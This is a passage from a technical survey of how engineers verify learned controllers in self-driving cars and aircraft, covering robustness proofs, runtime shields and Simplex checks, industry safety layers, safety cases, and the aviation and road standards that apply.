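Researchers mostly replace the missing formula with sample images. They take a hand-labelled photograph, let every pixel vary slightly, and check whether the network's answer can change. P is then easy to write because it only limits how far each pixel value may move.

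For the transformers in the competition, the limit was one step on a brightness scale of 255. A pedestrian taking one pace, or a cloud covering the sun, changes many pixels by far more than that. The proof therefore covers only images that look the same to a person as the original. It does not show what the network will do with the next photograph, even one of the same pedestrian a second later. The proof also depends on the labelled answer being right, because a network can be perfectly stable and still wrong, as one that never reported a pedestrian would be.

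Such proofs are still useful against one real danger, that a tiny disturbance changes the answer. Two of the three traffic-sign networks classified more than 95 per cent of ordinary German test signs correctly. The winning tool found damaging changes for 36 of the 45 combinations of image and permitted change, and no tool proved any combination safe. High accuracy on test images is therefore compatible with almost no provable stability. The result doesn't give a failure rate on the road, because a camera might never produce those exact changes.

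Researchers can train networks to be more stable, but this usually makes them less accurate. One classifier in the competition, trained to tolerate changes of up to 2 brightness steps, labelled 84 per cent of its test images correctly, and a tool could prove 66 per cent both correct and stable. A network of the same design, trained for changes of up to 8 steps, labelled 57 per cent correctly, which is too low for a task such as detecting pedestrians, and the tool could prove only 35 per cent both correct and stable.

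### Proofs with a model of the camera

A more ambitious substitute is a model of how the camera produces an image from the scene. The engineer can then state P in terms of positions and distances, which the model converts into pixels.

One set of questions in the competition uses three-dimensional scans of indoor scenes. For each scene, the proposers calculated the range of brightness each pixel could take if the camera moved slightly, and asked whether the network would still recognise the object. The winner settled 99 of the 100 questions, proving in 93 that the network would. However, the movements were tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or backwards. Covering one metre of travel at that scale would take 50,000 proofs for a single scene in which nothing else moved.

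Another set uses a learned camera model for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway. One network draws the camera image from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The controller uses that image to steer. Joined together, the two form one network with four inputs, so a question can cover every position in a range instead of every image near a photograph. Each question was whether the controller's output stays close to that of a simpler formula, which engineers could then use to analyse the aircraft's motion. The winner settled all 60 questions, with 59 proofs and one counterexample.

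These proofs cover only the images that the camera model can generate. They do not apply to a wet taxiway, a long shadow or another aircraft if the model's two numbers cannot represent it. Only a comparison with real photographs can show how much the model leaves out, and that evidence is statistical. The camera model is the more valuable of the two substitutes because it lets the engineer state a requirement about the road or taxiway, but it only moves the unproved step from the controller to the camera model.

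### Learned components that engineers can check

Tools can now answer all the standard questions about the ACAS Xu networks, even though the networks learned their advice from a table. These networks are small, and each of their inputs has a meaning. Another set of questions in the competition tests whether a trained controller for a small four-rotor flying robot is stable, meaning that it brings the robot back towards its target state. The winner settled all 80 questions, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. Those questions used a small trained network to approximate the robot's motion, so the result is only as good as that approximation. Corsi and colleagues similarly verify a learned component with two layers of 32 units, whose inputs are quantities such as distances measured by laser.

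Hand-written software can be as hard to verify as a large network. If a programmer wrote a lane detector that worked directly on pixels, an engineer would have just as much trouble specifying which images contain a lane. The difficulty of a proof therefore depends on the component's form, particularly its size and whether its inputs have agreed meanings. So the second premise of the safety argument can hold for a learned module too.

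### Turning a network into a decision tree

Engineers can also change the form of a component after training. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about its inputs, such as whether a ball's horizontal position is below 12, and each path through the questions ends in an action. A tree with 1,000 nodes has only about 500 paths, so a tool has about 500 cases to consider for each decision. Fitting a good tree directly is difficult, however. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, therefore trained a network first and used it as a teacher. Their method, VIPER, works as follows:

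1. Train a network by reinforcement learning until it performs well.
2. Let the network control the system, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Label each situation with the action the network would choose.
4. Fit a tree to all the labelled situations, giving the most weight to those where a wrong action would cost the most future reward.
5. Let the new tree take control, record its situations, and repeat from step 3. At the end, keep the best tree.

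Because the tree takes control after the first round, the data include situations caused by its own mistakes. This addresses the same weakness that led NVIDIA's team to add images of a car that had drifted off course. The weighting keeps the tree small by letting it ignore differences that hardly affect the result.

The trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes and scored as well as the networks on the video game Pong, a simplified version of Pong, and the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. To prove that the tree never misses the ball in simplified Pong, Bastani and colleagues used a solver to check that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. The result then follows by induction. The solver first found a starting position from which the tree loses. They fixed this by making the paddle in the game slightly longer, without changing the tree. For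 the original Pong, they had no model of how the game moves, so they could check only that small changes to the inputs don't change the tree's action.

These proofs apply only to the tree, so they don't cover a system that runs the network the tree was extracted from. The trees received positions and speeds rather than screen images. Bastani and colleagues consider this reasonable for safety-critical systems because a proof about motion needs those quantities anyway.

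*MAVIPER* (2022) extends VIPER to several agents that act at once. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best possible balance between size and performance. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that the trees can grow too deep for a person to work through, even though a computer can. It also notes that recent methods of this kind often rely on a trained network to find the objects in an image before the readable part begins, so the accuracy of the inputs again depends on perception. Success on problems as small as Pong and pole-balancing is little reason to expect that a tree of manageable size could replace a network that drives through a city from video.

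### When the model explains itself

Some driving models produce sentences before they act, such as "right lane clear, overtake". These explanations are not a substitute for analysing the network. Each one, even if perfectly accurate, concerns a single input, so a large collection of them is evidence only about the inputs the car has already met. A proof that the car never moves into an occupied lane would cover a whole region of inputs, including those it has not yet met.

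It is also uncertain whether the sentence influences the action. Guan and colleagues, who review work up to June 2026, list the grounding of language in action among the open challenges. They distinguish models by whether language is used to label the training data, give instructions, teach another model or generate the action. If the text is only a label, it may have no effect on the path while the car is driving. They add that earlier surveys of language-based driving focused less on whether language improves the driving itself and not just the answers and explanations. Zheng and colleagues warn against confusing reasoning supported by a large model with reasoning that has a formal guarantee. These are reviewers' judgements, not measurements of how often the words and actions are inconsistent, but they give no support for relying on the words.

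An engineer could measure the connection in a particular model by changing the sentence to "right lane occupied", leaving the images unchanged, and recording whether the car still changes lane. If it stayed in its lane in all of 1,000 independent trials, the 3/p rule would put the failure rate below 0.3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, for situations like those in the trials. This result would make the sentences more useful to accident investigators, but the guarantee would still be statistical and would apply only to that version of the model.

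An engineer can make the connection exact by restricting the language model to a short list of statements with fixed meanings, such as "right lane clear", and having a separate program choose the action from them. A model checker can then examine that program under every combination of statements. But the statements now serve as the beliefs of a decision-making module, with the language model as its perception system, so the car's safety depends on whether the right lane really is clear when the model outputs "right lane clear".

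## Putting a checked safety layer around a learned controller

Engineers can limit what a learned controller does without proving anything about the controller. They place a runtime check between the controller and the motors. The check inspects each proposed action and blocks any that could lead to harm. This works however large or opaque the controller is, because the proof covers only the check and the fallback that takes over when the check blocks an action.

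### A capable controller and a simple one

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture. As Tsai and Hariri recount in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), it pairs a high-performance controller with a verified fallback controller that takes over when safety is threatened. Each cycle has four steps:

1. The learned controller proposes an action.
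2. The runtime check predicts where the vehicle would be after one cycle of that action.
3. It tests whether the fallback controller, starting from there, could still keep the vehicle safe.
4. If so, the vehicle carries out the proposed action. If not, the fallback controller acts instead.

Suppose a robot moves along a line of squares towards a wall. In each cycle it can raise its speed by one, lower it by one or keep it the same, and it then moves as many squares as its new speed. Its top speed is three squares per cycle. The fallback controller always slows down. The robot is currently six squares from touching the wall and moving at two squares per cycle.

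| Proposed action | After one cycle | If the fallback controller then brakes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Speed 1, five squares left | Stops with five squares left | Allowed |
| Keep the same speed | Speed 2, four squares left | Stops with three squares left | Allowed |
| Speed up | Speed 3, three squares left | Moves two squares, then one, and hits the wall | Blocked |

Speeding up would not cause a collision in the next cycle, since the robot would still be three squares away. A check that looked only for immediate collisions would therefore allow it, and after that nothing could prevent the crash.

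The proof is by induction over cycles. Suppose that at the start of a cycle, the fallback controller could keep the robot safe from then on. The check approves an action only if this would still be true afterwards. If the check rejects the action, the fallback controller acts, and the robot stays safe by assumption. The proof does not depend on how the learned controller chooses the actions it proposes.

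### Computing the check from a specification

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), Alshiekh and colleagues showed how a computer can build such a check, which they call a shield, from a specification in temporal logic. It also needs a finite model of how the machine and its surroundings can move. For the robot, the specification is □¬(touching the wall), and the computation works backwards from the crash:

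1. List every combination of distance and speed in which the robot is not touching the wall.
2. Delete each combination from which every possible action leads to the wall or to a deleted combination.
3. Repeat step 2 until there is nothing left to delete.

The first round deletes speed 2 at one square from the wall, and speed 3 at one or two squares. The second deletes speed 3 at three squares, because even braking from there leads to speed 2 at one square. The third round deletes nothing. While the robot runs, the shield blocks any action that leads to a deleted combination, so it blocks speeding up in the example above.

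Here the shield and the Simplex check give the same result, because braking is the robot's best way to avoid the wall. If the robot could also steer, the shield might allow more actions, since it accounts for every possible escape and not just the one an engineer wrote into the fallback controller. A shield can also work during training, so the robot can learn without crashing.

The model has to include how the surroundings might change. Suppose the "wall" is the back of a lorry that can reverse by one square per cycle. A robot stopped one square away is then unsafe, so the first round deletes that combination. The next round deletes the combination in which the robot is stopped two squares away, and so on until none remain. This means that no shield can protect the robot, because it can neither reverse nor leave the lane.

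### Three conditions

The guarantee holds only if the check receives correct information about everything relevant, a safe fallback exists at every moment, and the switch to the fallback takes effect in time. In *Aero-VPA*, Lee (2026) measured what happens when a machine only partly meets these conditions. Lee simulated a small drone flying through forests under a learned controller, with and without a shield.

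The drone's camera covers only 73 degrees, and in roughly a quarter to a third of its decisions the controller commanded movement in a direction where the drone had no valid view. The shield therefore remembers measured distances for 15 seconds, which lets it account for trees beside and behind the drone. This works for trees because they stay in place, but the stored distances may be wrong for a person, who could have moved in that time.

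The fallback was a bigger problem. In a pilot of the shield's first version, 10 of the 11 crashes happened while the shield was flying the drone, and in most of those the drone hit an obstacle beside or behind the camera. Lee changed the shield to back the drone away along the path it has just flown, which was clear a moment earlier.

The drone also takes 0.24 seconds to start reacting to a command, and then approaches the new speed gradually, with a time constant of 0.5 seconds. If it is flying at 1.3 m/s when the shield commands a stop, it drifts another 1.3 × (0.24 + 0.5) = 0.96 m. At 5 m/s it would drift 3.7 m.

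On 180 missions, the improved shield cut the crash rate from 72.2 to 22.2 per cent and raised the success rate from 21.1 to 52.2 per cent. A drone that crashes this often is still unsafe, and Lee claims no formal guarantee for the shield.

Engineers can monitor some assumptions while the machine runs. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for learned safety certificates. Such a certificate gives every state a danger score, which must be at least 1 in any unsafe state and must never rise on average. If both conditions hold everywhere, the chance of ever becoming unsafe is no higher than the starting score. But a score learned from data may be wrong on the real machine.

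The monitor tests the certificate by simulating bets that it is wrong. It starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it at each step by 1 + λδ, where δ is the change in the score and λ is the size of the bet. If the certificate is right, the stake has at most a 5 per cent chance of reaching 20 during a run, so the monitor can raise an alarm at 20. The monitor takes only 0.43 milliseconds per step.

However, an alarm is evidence against the certificate, not a prediction of a crash, and it can come too late. Suppose the score starts at 0 and rises by 0.1 at every step, with λ fixed at 2. The stake then grows by a factor of 1.2 per step. After ten steps the score is 1, so the machine may already be unsafe, but the stake is only about 6. It takes 17 steps to pass 20.

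### Safe but stuck

A shield of this kind keeps the robot from harm but doesn't ensure that it reaches its goal. Suppose the learned controller is steering the robot to a charging point on the wall, and the shield blocks its command to move forward. The robot stays where it is, so the controller receives the same input and may repeat the command indefinitely. In Lee's drone study, the share of missions that ran out of time rose from 2.8 per cent without the shield to 23.3 per cent with it.

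A vehicle can also move safely but fail at its task. Tsai and Hariri tested this in a motorway simulator with a faulty planner that skipped checkpoints, entered restricted zones or wasted the time allowed. A Simplex check for collisions and similar dangers detected none of these faults, and 44 per cent of runs succeeded with or without it. Similarly, a check only for collisions would let a car drive down a closed motorway lane if the lane was empty.

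Their own monitor predicts whether the vehicle could still complete its mission after each command. It raised the success rate to 73 per cent and cut the share of runs that violated restricted zones from 31 to 15 per cent. A simpler monitor applied the same mission rules only to the present situation. It detected faults in 41 per cent of runs but did not improve the success rate, because it often intervened too late. As with the robot and the wall, the monitor has to intervene early enough, in this case while the vehicle still has a route to the goal.

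Many designs use stopping as the fallback. NVIDIA's *Autonomous Vehicles Safety Report* describes a system that returns control to the driver when conditions exceed its limits, and comes to a safe stop if it detects significant danger. But the safety of a car stopped in the middle lane of a motorway depends on what others do, as with the robot behind the reversing lorry.

Pulling onto the hard shoulder is better than stopping in the lane, but a car in the middle lane needs a gap in the next lane to do it. A strict Simplex check would have to ensure that such a gap was available at every moment, before anything had gone wrong. In dense traffic there often wouldn't be one, so the car could hardly use the middle lane. Engineers may reasonably decide that stopping in the lane is the least bad option, but then they have not proved that the fallback is safe.

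### A small network that chooses the action

Corsi and colleagues combine a runtime check with a learned component small enough to analyse. In their design, FEARL, a large model reduces images and an instruction, such as "move to the red circle", to a list of 12 to 128 numbers between −1 and 1. A network with two layers of 32 units then computes the action from this list and the safety sensor readings.

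An indoor robot, for instance, has 11 laser beams and can turn left, turn right or drive forward. One rule bans driving forward when the three middle beams all read less than 0.2 m. The small network must satisfy this rule whatever numbers the large model supplies. If it does, a hallucination in the large model can still send the robot to the wrong target but can't make it break the rule.

A verification tool divides the possible inputs into regions and certifies those where the small network appears to obey every rule. The runtime check is off in those regions, but elsewhere it replaces any action that breaks a rule.

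| Simulated task | Inputs certified | Actions replaced | Violations without and with the check | Success without and with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat playground | 99.4% | 0.09% | 0% and 0% | 100% and 100% |
| Indoor robot, custom model | 78.9% | 0.12% | 1.3% and 0% | 73.1% and 71.3% |
| Indoor robot, off-the-shelf model | 91.2% | 1.13% | 2.7% and 0% | 80.1% and 68.2% |
| Four-legged outdoor robot | 82.7% | 0.74% | 1.6% and 0% | 89.6% and 87.2% |

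The check did little harm to success rates in most of these tasks. The exception was the off-the-shelf model, whose success rate fell by 12 percentage points although the check replaced only about one action in 90. A run can last 500 steps, so at that rate the check would replace five or six actions, and a few forced turns may be enough to take a robot off its route.

The certificate gives 99.99 per cent confidence that the small network breaks a rule on at most 0.5 per cent of the possible inputs in the certified region. The share of operating time may differ. If the custom indoor robot met all possible inputs equally often, it could break a rule inside the certified region on up to 0.4 per cent of its steps.

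Real inputs are far from evenly spread across the region that the tool examined. Three of the twelve numbers from the custom model only indicate which of three targets to approach, so just three combinations of them occur in use, a tiny part of that region. In principle, the robot could spend a whole run inside the faulty 0.5 per cent. The tests found no violations, but the certificate alone doesn't rule them out.

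With three actions and five rules, a computer could easily check every step, and the faulty 0.5 per cent would then matter much less. Corsi and colleagues switch the check off where they can because finding a safe replacement becomes slow when a robot has continuous actions and many constraints. For a simple robot, the certificate is more useful for estimating, before deployment, how much the robot will depend on the check.

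The rules can leave the robot without a permitted action. Suppose the robot, whose laser beams are 18 degrees apart, drives straight at a flat wall and measures all distances from one point. At 19.5 cm, the beams on either side of the centre still read more than 20 cm, so the rules allow another step forward of about 6 cm. After that step, the five middle beams all read less than 20 cm. One rule then bans turning left, another bans turning right, and both ban driving forward. The robot has no stop action, so it has no permitted action left. This caused no violations in the reported tests, but it shows that sensible rules can still fail to meet the condition that a safe fallback always exists.

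Corsi and colleagues also tested the design on a real robot. The robot had no collisions in 18 runs with the check, but collided in 27.8 per cent of runs without it. It reached its goal in 61.1 per cent of runs either way. Eighteen runs are too few to establish a low collision rate, since a robot that collided in 15 per cent of runs would still have about a 5 per cent chance of avoiding collisions in all 18.

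The real robot's check also depends on what the laser detects. If a beam returns no valid reading, the software records three metres of clear space. That makes sense in a large empty room, but a shiny surface can also reflect a beam away, and the check might then let the robot drive into the surface.

### Checked, independent and formally verified

Several car companies describe a safety layer around a learned controller, but their descriptions support different claims. A trajectory is checked if something examines it before the car follows it. The check is independent to the extent that it doesn't fail for the same reasons as the controller. The check is formally verified only if someone has proved that it meets a written requirement under stated assumptions.

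Whether a check fails independently of the controller can matter more than how often the check fails. Suppose a learned controller proposes a dangerous trajectory once in 10,000 hours, and the check misses one dangerous trajectory in a thousand. If the two fail independently, a dangerous trajectory gets through once in 10 million hours. But suppose half the dangerous proposals occur because the perception system missed an object, and the check uses the same perception system. The check then misses all of those, so a dangerous trajectory gets through about once in 20,000 hours, which is only half as often as with no check.

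Waymo calls its AI-based validation layer independent and a "hard backstop", though the layer relies partly on reinforcement learning and techniques inspired by generative AI. An earlier post, Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, explains that the part of its model that generates trajectories also produces signals for validating them. If the layer in the car relies on those signals, a single perception error could affect both the plan and the check. Waymo's description of the layer includes neither a proof nor a figure for how often the layer rejects a trajectory.

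According to Kani's *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, the Mercedes-Benz CLA runs two complete driving systems in parallel, one learned end to end and one conventional. 日経ビジネス電子版's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), a Japanese report on an industry event, says that each of NVIDIA's two systems generates a trajectory, and an arbitration layer evaluates both and selects one in real time.

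Two separately built systems are probably less likely to make the same mistake than a controller and a check that share one model. But both systems' trajectories might be dangerous, so choosing between them is not equivalent to a Simplex check. A conventional trajectory that is safe now may also be unsafe after the car has followed the learned one for a second. To guarantee safety, the arbitration layer would have to accept the learned trajectory only if the conventional system could still take over safely afterwards.

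NVIDIA has published more about certification than about arbitration. Its safety report lists outside assessments of its development processes, chips and operating system, and of its driving software against United Nations requirements for complex electronic systems. The operating system meets the strictest level of the main automotive standard for malfunctions. This matters because a safety check can't work if the computer running it freezes, but certifying the operating system doesn't show that the arbitration layer picks the right trajectory. NVIDIA also describes its rule-based guardrails as deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output. Deterministic rules are easier to verify than learned ones, but they can still be wrong.

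General Motors and Mobileye both argue for what they call compound AI, which divides driving among several components. Agarwal, of General Motors, accepts that guardrails make an end-to-end model safer, but objects that its decisions remain hard to interpret and validate. The objection is fair if the aim is to find out why a car drives badly, but weaker as an objection about safety, because a complete Simplex check would not need to interpret the model's decisions. The check does need facts about the road, which a purely end-to-end model does not supply. In General Motors' design, the planner and the guardrails can both use the same readable object lists and maps, so an object missing from the list could cause both to fail.

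Mobileye says in *What are some common misconceptions in the AV industry?* (2026) that separate components with layered redundancy make driving easier to explain and validate. Mobileye also has a proof for the safe-distance rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, but the proof covers only the rules, not the software in a car.

| Company | What acts as a check | Independence | Proof or certification described |
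|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | A validation layer for every trajectory | Separate layer, but the driving model also produces validation signals | No proof |
| NVIDIA | Arbitration between learned and conventional trajectories | Two parallel driving systems | Certified processes and operating system, but no proof of arbitration |
| General Motors | Guardrails for physical limits, drivable space and safety margins | Planner and guardrails can share perception outputs | No proof |
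| Mobileye | Separate components and layered redundancy | Several independent types of sensor | Proof of driving rules, not of the software |

### The case for relying on the model

Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies that go further towards a single end-to-end network. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, argues for this approach on commercial grounds. He says Wayve wants to supply many manufacturers and fleets, and building a separate network for each would overload the company, so it needs one large model that adapts quickly to new uses and spreads the cost across all of them.

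The Japanese company Turing uses a single model for everything from camera images to control, 日経ビジネス電子版 reports, and has shown the car driving in places for which the model had no extra training. Turing is also building defensive driving into the model, so that it allows for a pedestrian who might step out from a spot the cameras can't see. This is a good answer to the complaint that learned drivers only react to what is visible, but it shows versatility without establishing a limit on how often the car fails.

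Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that purely end-to-end systems fall short of Waymo's safety standard for a service as large as its own. Waymo says it has tried the same tools, but the article gives no figures for the comparison. Axios points out that the standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt would favour Waymo, which has a long head start.

The two camps overlap. Waymo also favours fewer, larger models, trains the parts of its main model together from end to end, and wants data to determine what is relevant instead of "brittle human priors". The main difference is that Waymo keeps readable intermediate results and a separate check. At the event where Turing spoke, a PwC consultant said that most developers now combine rule-based safety constraints with end-to-end AI.

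A runtime check is compatible with Kendall's and Turing's arguments, and frequent software changes are a good reason to have one. Turing develops and tests more than 200 models a month, far too many to collect a substantial road record for each. A proof about a separate check and its fallback controller would still apply after every change of model, as long as the check, its sensors and the car stayed the same.

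## How proofs and test results enter a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers start with a claim that the whole vehicle is safe and divide it into smaller claims, until they can support each one with evidence such as a proof about a runtime check, a fleet's road record or a set of brake tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes the safety case as the main emphasis of new United Nations rules for automated driving, which set no single performance figure for a vehicle to reach.

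### A case for the motorway car

Suppose a company wants to show that on motorways, in daylight and dry weather, its layered car is at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver.

| Claim | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|
| The car drives itself only in the stated conditions | Tests of the map and of the rain and light sensors |
| The written requirements cover the dangers of motorway driving | Hazard analysis, legal review, and simulations that look for missing rules |
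| Every order to accelerate, brake or change lane comes from the decision-making module | Inspection or proof of how the software components connect |
| The module obeys its requirements | Model checking |
| When the module believes "safe", the gap is long enough | Component tests of perception, on recordings and on the road |
| The car moves as ordered | The safe-gap proof, and brake tests on a track |
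| The company detects failures after release and corrects them | Monitoring and incident reports |

A road record can directly support the top claim in a safety case, and it can also disprove a smaller claim. If several cars drive into closed lanes, something is wrong with the requirements, the perception or the module, even if the crash rate is very low.

The company also has to decide how much each part may contribute to the total risk. Suppose it allows ten dangerous failures per billion hours: six from perception, two from the brakes and tyres, one from the module and one from everything else. The model checker reduces only the module's share. It makes that share very small, but not zero, because the engineers may have left an input out of the search.

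### The same claim for an end-to-end controller

The safety case for a car with end-to-end learned control can keep the same top claim and claims about driving conditions and monitoring, but the middle of the argument has to change.

| Layered car | End-to-end car |
|---|---|
| The written requirements cover the dangers | The test scenarios and scoring rules cover the dangers |
| All orders come from the module | All orders come from the trained model |
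| The module obeys its requirements, and "safe" is true when the module believes it | The model drives safely in the stated conditions, according to simulation, track tests and the road record |
| No equivalent | The training data represent the stated conditions |
| The car moves as ordered, and the safe-gap proof applies | The car moves as ordered, but the proof applies only if tests show that the model keeps the gap |

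Most importantly, two claims, one supported by proof and the other by component tests, become a single claim that only tests of the whole model can support. In the invented budget, the model is now allowed seven dangerous failures per billion hours. By the 3/p rule, showing this at 95 per cent confidence would take about 430 million hours without such a failure. The layered car needs 500 million failure-free hours for its perception alone, so the proof doesn't reduce the amount of testing.

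The proof changes the kind of testing needed, because engineers can test perception largely on old recordings but have to test an end-to-end model by having it drive. They can also divide perception into parts, such as cameras and radar, and need much less evidence about each if they can show that the parts fail independently. Even so, no company is likely to collect enough evidence for either kind of car before release, so the safety case also needs a claim about monitoring after release.

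The developer of a car with end-to-end learned control can still use a proof in the safety case by adding a formally verified runtime check, but the case then also needs a claim that the check receives accurate information about the road.

### Formal proof as evidence in aviation

Aviation has established rules for using proofs as certification evidence. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, sorts software into five levels by the worst effect of a failure, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety). At the more demanding levels, developers must trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and each piece of code back to a requirement. They write tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code the tests exercise. If no test reaches a piece of code, this indicates that a test or requirement is missing or that the code has no purpose.

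A supplement, DO-333, lets developers replace some reviews and tests with formal proof. The notation must have an exact mathematical meaning, the method must never report that a requirement holds when it doesn't, and the developers must justify every assumption. They must also show by other means that the requirements are complete and that the program contains no unintended code. They still have to run some tests on the real hardware, because a proof about a program doesn't cover a faulty processor. If the motorway module were aircraft software, its developers could submit the model checker's result as evidence, but they would have to justify their model of the outside world and show that the tool was reliable enough.

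A trained network fits this scheme badly. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a network's intended behaviour comes from its training data and that people can't interpret its weights. Nobody can point to the weights that implement "brake for a stationary lorry". Measuring coverage doesn't help either. Every input exercises all the units to some degree, so a single test can give 100 per cent coverage.

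Regulators have nevertheless accepted a learned component in a minor role. Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, replaced a slow algorithm for recommending cruising altitudes with a small neural network. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so the software is at level D. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and Collins agreed on what evidence would be acceptable after Collins described the network's design, operating conditions, training data and test results. This was probably a favourable case, because engineers could compare the network with the algorithm it replaced. A network that steers from camera images usually has no such reference.

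### Aviation's unfinished rules for machine learning

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing learning assurance as a substitute for tracing requirements to code. Developers document how they collected and labelled the data and how they trained the model, then test the finished model on separate data and estimate numerically how well it will handle new inputs. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of the agency's latest concept paper, EASA treats a precise description of the operating conditions as a "proxy" for traceability. This proxy is weaker than tracing code, because a model can err under conditions its developers described perfectly. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) adds that EASA gives only limited guidance on getting from the operating conditions to the network.

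The guidance is still a draft. On 3 June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed a third issue of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and operations with no human user present. It took comments until 12 August. The agency had proposed detailed specifications in November 2025. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, these cover systems that assist people or work with them, and a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to particular areas of aviation. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will not initially accept machine learning in level A or B components.

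Some of the verified agents in this field could count as symbolic AI. In mefby's summary, EASA distinguishes between systems that draw their own inferences and programs in which people wrote every rule. The rescue robot's program has features of both, since people wrote its plans but it infers that the area is empty. Such an agent might therefore need to meet the new AI guidance even though a model checker can search it completely.

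The engineering bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. In August 2025 they aimed to publish it in June 2026, according to their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The two bodies plan to cover only levels C and D in the first version.

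The FAA objects that the draft focuses on how developers build a model rather than on the finished model. It would prefer requirements for measurable properties of the finished model, such as its expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in the input. The objection is reasonable because a well-documented process can still produce a bad network. But the FAA also wants requirements for how well the data cover every valid input, and nobody has a complete way to measure that for camera images.

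### Four standards for road vehicles

Road vehicles have several overlapping standards, which deal with different causes of danger.

| Standard | What developers have to address | Example on the motorway |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Dangers from malfunctioning electronics and software | The braking computer freezes |
| ISO 21448 | Dangers when nothing has malfunctioned, because the design or specification is inadequate or people misuse the system | Low sun hides the car ahead |
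| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI components, including their data, training, testing and monitoring | The training images include few motorcycles |
| UL 4600 | A safety case for the whole autonomous product, with independent assessment | The company has to show that all of these dangers are under control |

The crash in Tempe shows why ISO 26262 is not enough on its own. Uber's system recorded no sensor fault, so an analysis of how parts fail could have missed the danger. Developers who followed ISO 21448 would have had to look for situations that the working system handled badly, such as a person crossing the road outside a crosswalk, though the standard can't guarantee that they find them all.

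ISO 26262 grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the strictest. It recommends formal verification as one method at the higher grades but doesn't require it. It also lets developers divide a strict requirement between independent components. In one permitted division, a safety mechanism is assigned an entire grade D requirement, and the component it supervises needs only ordinary quality management. This gives companies a reason to put a checked safety layer around a learned controller. But the division is valid only if the two components don't fail for the same reason, which is hard to show when they share a perception system.

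### The UN regulation and Britain's draft principles

In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes two versions. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals, including Japan and the members of the European Union. A parallel technical regulation gives other countries, including the United States and China, a model they can choose to adopt.

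Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) put its entry into force about a month away, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027.

Under the UN rules, manufacturers will need a safety case, an audited system for managing safety, tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and monitoring after release. The required level of safety is that of a competent and careful human driver. CLEPA, the trade association for European car-parts makers, calls the rules "strictly technology-neutral" in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026). CLEPA helped write them, but its description fits, because they rely on safety cases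 more than on fixed pass-or-fail tests.

That neutrality is already under discussion. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that indexes UN working papers, summarises one that Japan submitted in October 2026. Japan is concerned that end-to-end systems reveal little about their decisions, that their behaviour is hard to reproduce, and that investigators may not find the cause of an accident. It proposes that countries discuss whether such systems need their own requirements. A paper from the Netherlands instead proposes regulating how companies manage AI, without product-specific tests or a new approval for each model update. That would suit a company that retrains often, but the FAA's objection to judging the process instead of the model could also apply here.

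Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law in 2024, but most of the detailed rules are still to come. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* reports that the first major operational provisions have taken effect and provide a legal basis for automated taxi and bus services. In June 2026 the government opened a consultation on ten draft safety principles for deciding which vehicles may drive themselves. According to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026), the consultation was to run until September and the full framework should follow by late 2027.

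The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) bases the principles on behaviour, such as obeying traffic law and responding to hazards. The proposed standard is that of a careful and competent driver, which is higher than the average driver's because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo's comparisons with ordinary human crash rates therefore don't establish whether a car meets it. The government also expects the whole fleet to be as safe as careful and competent drivers if each vehicle behaves like one. This is plausible for common mistakes, but a car can behave perfectly throughout an assessment and still have a defect that appears once in a million miles.

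None of these rules requires a separate decision-making module or bans end-to-end control. DO-178C comes closest to favouring an architecture, because its tracing requirements are much easier to meet with an explicit program. For road vehicles, the preference is weaker and comes from the effort of producing evidence. A manufacturer may use a single network, but it then has fewer intermediate results with which to persuade an assessor.

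### Reactions, rules and principles

A regulator can also examine different kinds of behaviour separately without prescribing how the software is built. Fisher and colleagues propose a three-level framework for doing this. The table gives examples for the motorway car.

| Level | Example in an aircraft | Example on the motorway | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
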